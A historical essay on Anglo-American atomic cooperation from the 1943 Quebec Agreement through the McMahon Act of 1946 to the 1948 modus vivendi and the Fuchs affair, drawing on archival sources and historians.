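In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Roosevelt and Churchill reasoned that pooling "British and American brains and resources" would produce the bomb sooner, and that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste resources. They then agreed on five points.

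1. Neither country would ever use the bomb against the other.
2. Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent. The wording is symmetrical, but only the United States was going to have a bomb in this war. In practice the clause gave the prime minister a veto over an American weapon, and it is hard to think of anything else in the agreement that cost Roosevelt as much.
3. Neither would give information about the project to third parties without the other's consent. Canada was a partial exception. It did not sign, but Churchill sent its prime minister, Mackenzie King, a secret copy on the day of signing.
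4. The president would decide what industrial or commercial benefits Britain could have after the war. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". This answered the suspicion that Britain was really after atomic power stations, and it left any British nuclear industry dependent on a future president's goodwill. The clause did not mention a British bomb.
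5. A Combined Policy Committee would sit in Washington, with three Americans (Stimson, Bush and Conant), two Britons (Field Marshal Sir John Dill and the minister J. J. Llewellin) and one Canadian (C. D. Howe). It would agree the programme of work, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

The last clause also set the rules for sharing information. Committee members and their immediate advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could exchange research fully, but only if they worked on "the same sections of the field". Information on the design and operation of large plants would be shared under "ad hoc arrangements" that the committee had to approve.

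Groves used these rules to hold back as much as he could, as his biographer Robert Norris points out in a comment under Wellerstein's article, quoting his own book. The passage on ad hoc arrangements gave Groves the language he needed. One of his first steps was to show the British a progress report he had written for Roosevelt, and its scale staggered them.

Conant therefore got most of what he had wanted on plants in December 1942. Britain's main gain was that British scientists could now work on bomb design, where he and the committee had wanted no exchange at all. The historian Geoffrey Skinner has argued, in a thesis that Lee discusses, that the United States sought a monopoly as soon as a bomb looked feasible. The restrictions of 1943 and Groves's later conduct fit that view. It is harder to reconcile with the decision to let foreign scientists help design the weapon at Los Alamos.

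### The British at Los Alamos

Chadwick, Oliphant, Peierls and the physicist Francis Simon reached Washington almost as soon as the leaders signed. Chadwick led the British mission at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. The mission never had more than about 30 scientists, while at their peaks the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee employed close to 75,000 people and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state almost 51,000.

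Nearly a third of the long-term members led research groups. William Penney, an expert on blast waves, belonged to the laboratory's five-person inner planning group and was the only Briton on the committee that listed Japanese cities as targets. Geoffrey Taylor's work on explosions helped the laboratory predict the effects of the first test, including the height of the cloud.

In the experiment that Los Alamos called the Dragon, Frisch's group dropped a slug of enriched uranium compound through a hole in a larger assembly of the same material. For a fraction of a second, as the slug passed the middle, the combined material could sustain a rapidly growing chain reaction, but the slug fell clear before the reaction could run away. From the results, the laboratory learned how much uranium-235 the bomb needed. Lee credits them with removing the need to test the uranium bomb before using it.

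American verdicts on the mission varied with the date and the audience. In August 1945 Groves thanked Chadwick for the mission's "great contributions to the success of our project". The official American history called the British part "in no sense vital" and the engineering contribution "practically nil". By 1963 Groves was willing to call Britain "helpful". Lee concludes that the United States would have beaten Germany to the bomb without the mission, but might not have had one ready by August 1945. This seems fair. A few dozen people were too few for their labour to matter in a project of this size, but several worked on calculations that were holding up the design.

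British scientists learned a good deal about how to build a bomb but much less about how to make the material for one. Wellerstein notes that the Americans kept them almost entirely out of Hanford, which Chadwick visited once, though they learned much about plutonium at Los Alamos. Groves had also divided the project into compartments, so each scientist knew mainly his own part. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British mission, was passing what he learned to the Soviet Union. Conant's concern about secrecy was therefore justified, although he had underestimated what the British could contribute.

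### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

The Quebec Agreement did not clearly cover what would happen after the war. Churchill and Roosevelt settled this at Hyde Park on 19 September 1944, in a record of their conversation that runs to three short paragraphs (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

In one paragraph they rejected the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's proposal to tell the world about the bomb as a step towards international control. Another paragraph called for enquiries into his activities. *Bush's Memo of Conference* describes the president as "very much disturbed" about security and wanting to know how far Bohr could be trusted. The two leaders also noted that when a bomb was ready "it might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese".

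The middle paragraph mattered most to Britain. Under it, the two governments were to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, both military and commercial, "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper this was a large gain, because it extended the partnership into peacetime, prevented either country from ending it alone, and included the commercial side, on which Churchill had given up his claims a year earlier. But the two men created no committee to carry it out and left "full collaboration" undefined, although the history of the Quebec Agreement had already shown how much could depend on such a phrase.

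### British consent to use the bomb

In April 1945 Field Marshal Wilson, who represented Britain on the Combined Policy Committee, cabled Anderson that the Americans planned a test in July and an attack on Japan in August. At the end of May the two sides agreed to record British consent to the attack at a committee meeting. Anderson asked Churchill for authority on 29 June, Churchill initialled the request on 1 July, and Wilson gave formal consent in Washington on 4 July.

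These dates come from *The Nuclear Certificate*, a British Academy study that relies on a minute Cherwell wrote in 1953 because Churchill could no longer remember the sequence. Churchill never took the question to his Cabinet. When Anderson suggested in March 1944 that they should at least tell the ministers in charge of the armed services, Churchill wrote "I do not agree." Britain voted in a general election the day after Wilson spoke. Attlee, who became prime minister that month, later recalled that when the wartime coalition broke up in June, he had not known the bomb was nearly ready.

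The American record is mixed. The government asked for Britain's consent, as the agreement required, and waited for an answer, but it had already settled on a plan and the month for carrying it out. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto, 2015) cites Truman's diary entry of 25 July, three weeks after Britain consented, in which he wrote that the Americans would use the weapon by 10 August. There is no sign that Churchill thought of refusing, and nobody knows what Truman would have done if he had. The clause had also become a formality for Britain, where two men decided for the whole government in two days.

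### Whom the papers bound

Both governments eventually treated the Quebec Agreement as a proper international agreement. The UK Parliament's treaty database lists it as a bilateral treaty in force from the day of signing, with no step beyond signature (*Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, 1943). The State Department later printed it in the official American treaty series (*Agreement between the United States and the United Kingdom governing collaboration*, 1943). Under American law, however, it was only a sole executive agreement, which a later Act of Congress could override. The British government did not publish the text until 1954, and before then neither side could appeal to it in public.

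Officials deliberately kept the bomb project secret from Congress. In a covering letter of 16 December 1942, Bush warned Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous" to secrecy to have to defend a request for money before an appropriations committee (National Security Archive, 1942). The army had started the work with construction funds it already held. Keeping the bomb secret from Congress also meant hiding any promises about it, including a foreign veto over its use. Brown writes that officials still had to disclose the consent clause when a new congressional committee on atomic energy began work in 1947.

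Even within the executive branch, few people understood what Roosevelt had agreed to. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush says that before Quebec he had advised the president only on wartime exchange, and had told him so. He did not know what advice Roosevelt had taken on the other terms, which would include the veto and the limits on British industry.

American officials later held that the agreement had been purely a wartime measure. Arneson's memorandum for the State Department gives the agreement's "sole object" as finishing the weapon as soon as possible during the war. That reading fits the rules on information, which the two leaders tied to bringing the project to fruition, but it fits the other clauses poorly. The promise never to use the bomb against each other and the consent clause have no end date, and the clause on commercial rights is entirely about the years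 after the war. The leaders also included no expiry date for the agreement as a whole and no way to withdraw. The body meant to settle disputes over the text had equal numbers of Americans and others, so neither side could outvote the other.

Promises seem to have held better when more officials had to act on them. Roosevelt's spoken assurance of June 1942 lasted about six months, because the people running the project had no instructions to follow it. The Quebec Agreement gave named officials a committee to attend and a list of duties, and they grudgingly kept to its terms until the end of the war, even after Roosevelt's death in April 1945.

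Not even one department backed the Hyde Park paper. Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government. According to Military Wiki, which quotes the memoir of Kenneth Nichols, a senior officer on the project, someone misfiled the American copy, and neither Stimson nor General Marshall, the army chief of staff, knew it existed. This story is second-hand but fits Brown's account. When the British cited the document after Roosevelt's death, Groves doubted it was genuine.

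## A statute that overrode the promises: the McMahon Act of 1946

When the war ended, American officials told the British that the supply of atomic information would stop until the two governments had made new arrangements. Clement Attlee, prime minister since July, went to Washington in November 1945 partly to make them. He came home with a memorandum in which he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, said they wanted "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Less than nine months later Truman signed the McMahon Act, under which an American who gave Britain the designs of a plutonium plant could go to prison for 20 years.

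### What the November memorandum promised

Attlee wanted international control of the bomb, and he wanted the wartime partnership to continue until such control existed. At the Washington meeting on 15 November, the three leaders publicly proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The next day they signed a separate memorandum in which they called for full and effective cooperation, agreed to keep the Combined Policy Committee and the joint body that bought uranium, and asked the committee to recommend how to do this.

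The committee took this up in December. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, explained that the visit had been too short to prepare a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement, so General Groves and Sir John Anderson had written headings for discussion instead. Patterson stressed that the new document would replace the Quebec Agreement entirely, including the clause that let the president decide Britain's commercial rights. The committee asked Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to draft another executive agreement.

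The draft the committee considered in early 1946 was close to what Britain wanted. According to Arneson, it provided for full exchange of the information each country needed for its own atomic programme. Truman and Attlee would also exchange letters lifting all restrictions on Britain's industrial use of atomic energy.

Two things then stopped the Americans from agreeing. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the American members doubted whether they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a war. They also pointed to Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires members to register new international agreements for publication. A published Anglo-American atomic pact might wreck the talks on international control before they began.

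In April the British suggested avoiding a new agreement by recording the terms in the committee's minutes. The American members, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the basis of cooperation and that they would have to report it. The committee deadlocked on 15 April, and the dispute went to the two leaders.

### Attlee and Truman disagree

Attlee cabled Truman on 16 April that "full and effective cooperation" had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of uranium. The Americans held most of the engineering knowledge only because the Allies had agreed to build the plants in the United States.

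Truman answered on the 20th, in a message he later quoted in his memoirs (Truman, in *Control of Atomic Weapons*). He argued that the Quebec Agreement had not obliged the United States to help Britain build plants after the war, so any such duty had to come from the November memorandum. He called the memorandum's language "very general" and said nobody had told him that it meant help with a plant. "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum," he wrote. He also thought that helping Britain build a plant would be unwise for both countries. People could say that the three governments had called for international control one day and agreed to spread the means of production the next.

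The British asked Mackenzie King to back them, but he declined, according to Acheson (1946), *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*. The Canadian embassy instead wrote that King's understanding of the disputed memorandum was evident from Canada's practice of giving the Americans full information on all its atomic work. An American official was stationed permanently at the Canadian plant at Chalk River. Acheson saw the letter as a way of avoiding the question, and diplomatically it was, but the practice it described was much closer to Attlee's reading than to Truman's.

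Attlee replied on 7 June with a long history of the project. He wrote that Britain had helped the American effort "in the confident belief" that it would freely receive what the Americans learned, and had meanwhile concentrated on radar and jet engines. The Quebec Agreement had not ruled out exchanging information on large plants but had left it to special arrangements. British negotiators had said openly that their programme would include such plants. He asked why the two countries should stop sharing information when they were still cooperating on uranium, which benefited the United States. He closed by asking for the "full information" to which he believed Britain was entitled.

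Truman had the better case on the Quebec Agreement, which promised arrangements on plants only where they would help to finish the wartime project. His case on the memorandum was weaker. He maintained that it covered only basic science, but "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" suggests something broader, and the committee's own draft had understood it that way. Still, the British had accepted a phrase that both sides could sign without settling whether it included the plants, which the British needed most. Truman never answered the June cable. He wrote in his memoirs that he could not state any policy to Britain until Congress had acted.

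### How the information section hardened

Congress had been debating atomic energy since October 1945, mainly over whether soldiers or civilians should run the programme. Truman first backed a bill that Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced at the War Department's request. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of American secrecy rules, describes it as largely based on a draft by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the science advisers who in 1942 had argued for limiting exchange with Britain. The bill would have given great power to an administrator, who in some circumstances could be a serving officer. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, anyone who disclosed atomic information would have faced up to five years in prison or a fine of up to $100,000.

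May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. Scientists from the wartime laboratories, among them Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, came to Washington to protest. They objected to military control and to secrecy that would have stopped them sharing findings with colleagues abroad. Unions, farmers' groups and the League of Women Voters supported them. May added a second day on 18 October, but opposition grew and Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

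On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired a new Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced his own bill, which reflected the scientists' views much more closely. A commission of civilians would control the whole programme. The bill separated "basic scientific information", which would circulate freely, from related technical information, which the government would restrict. Basic information included results, but not the processes or techniques for getting them. Scientists could therefore have published that a certain reaction produced plutonium, but not how to build a reactor to do it on a large scale.

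Witnesses at the hearings doubted that anyone could draw this line. W. H. Davis said that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Senator Johnson observed that almost every physicist who testified had called peaceful and military uses inseparable. He recalled them saying that a country using uranium for power was about 75% of the way to a weapon. Groves had made a similar point in November, testifying that getting the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the bomb.

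The spy cases further weakened the argument for openness. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 and exposed a spy ring in Canada. Truman, Attlee and King knew about it when they met in November, but the public learned of it only in February 1946, when McMahon's bill was still in committee. One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in the project's Montreal laboratory and was later imprisoned. Brown writes that Nunn May's case cast doubt on the judgement of the scientists who wanted international control, because he justified himself by appealing to social responsibility in much the same terms as they did. The title of the bill's section 10 changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

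Groves opposed McMahon's bill throughout, partly because he thought its security provisions weak. He also wanted military custody of the bombs and part-time commissioners. He got neither, but the senators added a liaison committee of officers from the War and Navy Departments. Heavy penalties for disclosing secrets were added late in the drafting, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the research website The President and the Bomb. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A conference committee then removed most of the substantive amendments. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

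### What the Act said

Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the legal category of restricted data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. It excluded only data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided could be published without harming the common defence and security.

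Under this definition, atomic information is restricted as soon as someone produces it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. Specialists therefore call atomic information "born classified". The definition also covers information that doesn't belong to the government, and Congress made no exception for data that had come from British scientists. Read literally, the Act would have stopped an American official from sending a British physicist a copy of the physicist's own bomb calculation from Los Alamos.

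The penalties depended on the offender's intent. A person who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it. Disclosing data to give an advantage to "any foreign nation" carried up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $20,000, or both. If the person merely had reason to believe that the data would benefit a foreign nation, the maximum was ten years and $10,000. The phrase "any foreign nation" covered allies as well as enemies. No prosecution could start without the attorney general's express direction, so an official who helped Britain with the president's approval might never have stood trial. But he would have depended on the goodwill of that attorney general and his successors.

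Congress also barred exchange with other nations on the industrial uses of atomic energy until it declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive uses were in place. The president could not meet this condition alone, because a joint resolution needs both houses. Britain could not meet it either, because worldwide safeguards would have needed Soviet agreement, so in practice Moscow could block Anglo-American exchange on atomic power by refusing a system of control. Even a declaration would have reopened only the industrial field, since the clause did not cover weapons information.

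The Act treated the various things that Britain might have wanted quite differently.

| What Britain might want | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Basic science | The Commission was to encourage its circulation |
| Know-how for power reactors | No exchange until Congress declared that safeguards were effective |
| Designs of plutonium or enrichment plants | Restricted data |
| Bomb designs | Restricted data |
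| Enriched uranium or plutonium | The Commission could not supply any foreign government |
| American firms to build or run plants in Britain | Illegal for anyone to help produce fissionable material abroad |
| Uranium ore | Exports possible under licence, while the Commission had orders to buy supplies for the United States |

Congress therefore left open the field of uranium ore, where the United States needed foreign help, and closed the fields where Britain needed American help. There is no sign that it had Britain in mind. The clauses name no country, and a government that expected to keep a monopoly would naturally want to buy ore and keep its designs secret.

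Under Section 8, an "international arrangement" would override any conflicting part of the Act. Congress defined the term as a treaty approved by the Senate or an international agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress", and the override applied only to arrangements made after the Act. The Quebec Agreement, the Hyde Park aide-mémoire and the November memorandum did not qualify because they were older than the Act and Congress had never approved them. The executive agreement that Groves, Makins and their Canadian colleague had set out to draft would also have needed congressional approval to qualify.

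The *Policy of Commission* section of the U.S. Code still bars exchange until international safeguards exist, but it now makes an exception for exchange under another section of the law. After 1946, Congress used exceptions of this kind to allow exchange with Britain again.

### Why Britain was excluded

One explanation is that Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised, and the British did little to inform it. A British diplomat who negotiated on the subject from 1946 and later chaired the UK Atomic Energy Authority recalls in a WGBH interview, *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, that the embassy hardly lobbied Congress. He says that going behind the State Department and the White House was "very delicate business", and that the British had no idea the administration was keeping the agreements from Congress. Some senators were upset when they found out, but he doubts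 that telling them earlier would have made any difference, because so many Americans saw atomic energy as an American secret that the country could keep.

Events in 1947 support his doubt. When the administration disclosed the British veto to the new joint committee of Congress early that year, it also had to admit that Britain was receiving half the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In November, after consulting the committee, the administration reopened talks with Britain. Arneson lists its aims as tidying up the wartime agreements and getting more uranium, and does not include restoring the exchange of information. This is an imperfect test, because relations with the Soviet Union had worsened since 1946, and a few well-informed senators might have argued for an exemption in the spring of that year. But the people who learned of the promises were mostly keen to be rid of them.

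Truman may not have known when he took office how closely Britain had been involved, but Attlee's cable of 7 June set out the whole history eight weeks before Truman signed the Act, so ignorance cannot explain his part in it.

A second explanation is that American officials wanted Britain out. They had certainly stopped the exchange well before Congress did. The flow of information ended with the war, and the committee was deadlocked by mid-April, before either house had voted on McMahon's bill. Brown says that Groves, Bush and the secretary of state, James Byrnes, opposed the November 1945 terms. Groves was also one of the three people the committee had asked to draft the new agreement.

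The officials' argument about the United Nations looks partly like a pretext. They sincerely worried about the talks, and Truman repeated the point to Attlee at length. But, as Attlee pointed out, they were content to keep cooperating secretly over uranium. In January 1948, when the United States badly wanted British uranium, the two governments recorded the modus vivendi as an agreed minute of the Combined Policy Committee, the same device the American members had rejected in April 1946. Roitto titles one section of his study of these months "Hiding behind the UN Charter", and argues that the Americans used the bomb to strengthen their position in the post-war world.

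Roitto also finds a cause in London. Attlee's government was trying to arrange secret cooperation while MPs kept asking about atomic energy, which came up in Parliament about 150 times in 1945 and 1946. He thinks this scrutiny narrowed the government's options, while Margaret Gowing, the historian of the British project, held that Parliament had little say or interest. Even if Roitto is right, this scrutiny was probably a minor factor, because the American objections that Arneson lists concern the United Nations and the safety of British plants, which had little to do with Parliament.

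Hostile officials do not explain the text of the Act, though. Groves helped shape the failed May–Johnson bill and fought the McMahon bill that passed instead. Congress overruled him on civilian control but came to share his view on secrecy, for its own reasons.

The remaining explanation is that fear of spies and pride in the American monopoly made sharing unattractive regardless of what Congress knew. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* concludes from the legislative record that members cared much more about controlling information than about spreading it. They thought the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic secrets, and the news from Canada strengthened that belief. The history also cites the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's suggestion that many Americans had great faith in secrecy partly because the government had kept the bomb secret from them until it exploded.

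McMahon's December version of the bill, written two months before the public knew of any spies, already restricted technical information. Britain had much of the basic science and was asking for plant designs, so even the most open version of the bill would have refused it what it wanted most. The spy cases probably explain why the freer category of basic information was lost and why the penalties were so harsh. They also made it harder to argue for an exception for Britain, since Nunn May was British.

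Fear and the monopoly therefore explain the Act best. The officials' conduct explains why Britain was already getting so little when the Act passed, and secrecy about the wartime agreements explains at most why nobody wrote in an exception. These causes also reinforced one another. Officials hid the agreements from Congress, so the members who wrote the law had no reason to think they were breaking a promise.

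Truman's memoirs, serialised in 1956, emphasise Congress's role. By the time Attlee's June cable arrived, he wrote, it was clear that any bill Congress passed would "seriously hamper and restrict" cooperation with the British. This is accurate, but it suggests that he would otherwise have cooperated, when his own message of 20 April had already refused Britain's main request. The Act still mattered because it meant that only Congress could undo the refusal, which Truman or a later president could otherwise have quickly reversed alone.

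### London after the Act

The diplomat whom WGBH interviewed remembered the Act as "a considerable shock", since Britain had been negotiating for about a year to restore the wartime relationship. But the Act ended little cooperation on 1 August, because most of the British scientists were already going home and plant information had stopped arriving when the war ended. After the Act, Britain could no longer hope to get the information by persuading the president.

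Cooperation continued in two areas that also served the United States. The two governments kept buying uranium together, having agreed in July 1946 to split new ore equally for the time being. They also kept exchanging intelligence on other countries' atomic work. The diplomat pointed out that officials could not discuss how to monitor atomic explosions without learning a good deal about atomic weapons. British scientists stayed on good terms with their American colleagues, and some information passed in conversation. The Americans also declassified a growing amount of information, which anyone could then use.

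Britain had begun preparing to go ahead alone before the Act. Officials drew up contingency plans for making plutonium in September 1945, and the government soon began setting up a research establishment at Harwell in Oxfordshire. Attlee had also lost some of his faith in international control. At a meeting of Commonwealth prime ministers in the first half of 1946, he said he was inclined to be sceptical that an international inspectorate could do the job, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*. If he was right, Congress's condition for renewed exchange would never be met.

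In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Attlee left out the main economic ministers, although the sudden end of Lend-Lease had badly damaged the British economy and the armed forces were still spread around the world. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, persuaded his colleagues. "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development," he told them. A diplomat recalled that the government eventually announced the project in the House of Commons, but hardly anyone noticed.

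Two prominent scientists opposed the decision for different reasons: the physicist Patrick Blackett, and Sir Henry Tizard, who had taken Britain's radar secrets to Washington in 1940.

How far the McMahon Act caused the British bomb is open to argument. Brown treats it as one of two triggers, along with the lack of any agreement at the United Nations. The diplomat thought a British programme was "a natural, and indeed an inevitable step" for a country at the centre of the Commonwealth that had just won a war, and he noted that the routes to a reactor and to a bomb are the same for much of the way. The early planning supports his view, as does the Churchill government's decision in 1941 to acquire a bomb. But according to Truman's memoirs, the British position in 1946 was that, until international control took effect, the United States should either make atomic weapons available to Britain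 or supply the data it needed to start its own production. Congress ruled out both. Britain would probably have built reactors anyway, but the Act meant that it had to design its own plants and its own bomb, at its own expense.

In June 1947, Bevin candidly told the American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, that people in London felt the United States had not observed the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park (Douglas, 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*). Douglas replied that his government was bound by the express terms of the legislation.

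## Bargaining after the cutoff: uranium, spies and partial exchange, 1947 to 1955

In June 1947 the American ambassador told Bevin that the law bound the US government. Britain still had uranium and a say over the use of the bomb, and the Americans wanted control of both.

During the war the Combined Policy Committee allocated all the uranium the two countries bought jointly to the American bomb programme. This left Britain with no reserve, as its representatives pointed out in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*. After the two governments agreed in July 1946 to split new ore equally, Britain's share piled up because the country did not yet have a large reactor to use it in. By the end of 1947 the British stock was about 3,200 tons, and the American programme was running short.

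After senators learned of the consent clause in early 1947, Arthur Vandenberg, the chairman of the foreign relations committee, and Bourke Hickenlooper, the chairman of the joint committee on atomic energy, strongly urged the administration to get rid of it. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state who negotiated its removal, recalled this in a note attached to Jessup (1950), *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

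### What uranium was worth

Uranium gave Britain leverage because the Americans needed it sooner than Britain did. An official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told the two senators that some of the commission's plants would have had to close without a new arrangement, while Britain could leave its stock untouched for a year or two with little disadvantage. The veto gave Britain less leverage, because Britain had never used it to stop anything and a president at war might have ignored it.

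Britain's position was also weaker than the 3,200 tons might suggest. Most of the ore came from the Belgian Congo, so future supplies depended on Belgium. Britain also badly needed American money. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), Lovett warned colleagues on 24 November that many in Congress wanted uranium clauses in the law for the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe. He opposed this because he thought no British government could sell such an asset for a sum that would do little to ease its financial crisis, and his colleagues agreed not to tie uranium to aid. But when talks opened on 10 December, he told the British, according to the State Department's minutes, that the Americans had hurried to keep the matter out of the debate on aid. The British could infer that Congress might tie aid to uranium if the talks failed.

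The Americans also had to decide what to offer in return. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed to the strict limits in the McMahon Act. Vannevar Bush suggested that British requests might count as basic scientific information, which the Act let the commission circulate. The commission's lawyer replied that Congress had written that passage to govern declassification, not to permit secret exchange with allies. Lovett's assistant Edmund Gullion objected that if the Americans offered no information, the British would have no particular reason to part with their ore. The Americans eventually agreed to offer whatever exchange would serve their national security.

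In February 1947 the same committee had heard that the Act barred exchanging information with other nations. By December American officials assumed there were "considerable areas" in which they could cooperate. Congress had not amended the Act in between, but the uranium shortage had become acute.

### The modus vivendi of January 1948

According to Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, the British delegates arrived with Cabinet instructions not to ship any of their uranium stock. The Americans showed them the supply figures and argued that nobody in the Western world could feel secure if American bomb production slowed. Midway through the talks the delegates went home to consult, and they came back ready to agree. Lovett was reporting a success to the joint committee of Congress, so he may have exaggerated their initial resistance.

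On 7 January 1948 the three governments recorded the modus vivendi in the Combined Policy Committee's minutes. It cancelled every atomic agreement among them except those on patents, joint uranium buying and Brazil, and the public declaration of November 1945. Britain lost its say over the bomb, the Hyde Park promise of full collaboration after the war, and the undertaking of "full and effective cooperation" that Attlee had obtained in Washington. A duty to consult replaced its veto over disclosure to third countries. In return, Britain was freed from the Quebec clause that had let the president decide its commercial rights in atomic energy.

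Both countries received a uranium allowance for 1948 and 1949. The figures below are in tons.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| For reactors | 2,547 a year, including 370 to fill a new one | 600 in all, to fill two new ones |
| Ore being processed | 2,800 | 770 |
| Reserve | 2,547, falling to 2,176 by the end of 1949 | 660 |

The United States would take everything the Congo produced in both years. If the American reserve still fell short, the committee would earmark ore from the British stock each quarter and normally ship it at the end of the year. Britain's allowance was 2,030 tons, so the Americans could draw on roughly 1,170 tons of the stock.

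Britain's obligations on ore were set in tons, with a timetable. The United States agreed to cooperate in areas that the committee might choose, as far as each country's laws allowed. The committee began with nine areas, including radioactive isotopes, the detection of distant nuclear explosions, and natural-uranium reactors that put their heat to use. Bomb design was not among them. The American members of the group handling the exchange answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, so the commission could decide what to hand over within each area.

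Britain even asked its partners to agree on what it could tell the Commonwealth. Scientists from New Zealand had worked on a small research reactor at Harwell and were about to go home. The British submitted a list of subjects they wanted to discuss with such countries, including the reactor's design, and the committee approved it.

Lovett's lawyers advised that a modus vivendi was an informal, interim arrangement that did not need the Senate's consent. Either side could therefore drop it easily. But Lovett told the joint committee what it contained, and the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, also knew about it. Unlike Truman with the Hyde Park paper, any later president who dropped it would have known that it existed.

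### What reached Britain

Lovett told the joint committee that the exchange of information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor" and that the Americans stood to learn more than they gave. This was partly salesmanship, but the first months went much as he predicted. In May and June 1948 three American reactor specialists visited Britain under the heading of natural-uranium reactors, and Lilienthal thanked the British for their openness. The visitors reported home that Britain's plutonium programme looked like a weapons programme, and the commission promptly asked the secretaries of state and defence to discuss what this meant for cooperation.

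The news should not have surprised the State Department, because the British embassy had told it in March that Britain was working on atomic weapons. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members* (1948), Lovett reminded his colleagues that they had entered the talks to get uranium and had achieved this "most handsomely". The American members left the arrangement alone but decided not to propose any more areas of exchange. According to the State Department's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1948), an American defence official regretted the next day that work on detecting explosions had not started. The committee did not approve the minutes of that meeting until September 1949, although Lovett had wanted it to meet often.

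Arneson, probably writing for the 1953 Bermuda summit, says exchange continued in all nine areas but was "more restrictive" than Britain would have liked. He blames the McMahon Act, but that can be only part of the reason, because the officials who chose not to widen the list had recently shown they could interpret the Act flexibly.

Britain might have done better by releasing ore only as information arrived. The quarterly reviews would have made this possible, and the Americans had agreed among themselves not to propose linking the two. But with Congress about to vote on aid, a British government would have found it hard to withhold uranium over a dispute about reactor designs.

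Britain still had some leverage after 1948, because the Americans wanted its help in buying uranium from South Africa and because it had reactor knowledge of its own. An undated American paper, *Some Considerations in Support of the Technical Cooperation Program*, warned that Belgium and other countries were turning to Britain, France and the Netherlands for reactor help that the United States had refused. The paper argued that the American position on ore suffered whenever exchange was cut back.

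### Bombers without a veto

Britain soon had reason to regret losing the consent clause. In the summer of 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, American bombers that could be adapted to carry atomic bombs arrived in Britain, and the two governments had no explicit agreement on their use. The Americans also wanted bases. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Base Rights for the United States in Return for Military Aid* (1948) proposed that military aid should normally go with talks on bases. Britain had admitted the bombers without asking for atomic information or a formal say in their use.

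The question of consulting Britain before using the bomb came up again during the Korean War. In December 1950, after Truman carelessly suggested at a press conference that he might use the bomb in China, Attlee flew to Washington. Truman told him that the two countries had always been partners in the matter and that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better.

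Truman's advisers were alarmed. Lovett reminded them how hard senators had pushed to remove the consent clause. Arneson drafted milder wording for the public communiqué, in which Truman said only that he wished to keep the prime minister informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. Jessup records that the British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own.

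### Fuchs and the merger talks

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Britain now pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons. Talks that autumn and winter dealt with combining the two programmes. The Americans wanted to concentrate production in North America, while the British wanted access to American weapons and knowledge without giving up their own project.

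On 27 January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, head of theoretical physics at Harwell, signed a confession that he had given the Soviet Union information on atomic and hydrogen bombs. Police arrested him on 2 February. Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, later wrote that the talks were back where they had started and stayed in a "deep freezer" for the rest of his time in office.

The confession gave opponents of sharing a very strong argument, because Britain had sent Fuchs to Los Alamos and still employed him in a senior post. But Brown thinks a merger was already unlikely by then. The Defense Department doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants, and the United States already had its uranium. Without Fuchs the talks might have produced a wider exchange of information, but probably not a joint programme.

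Brown also writes that Fuchs's confession ended the modus vivendi. Arneson contradicts this, describing the arrangement as still governing relations years later, with the ore allocations and limited exchange continuing. The confession seems to have ended the talks on further cooperation but left the existing bargain in place.

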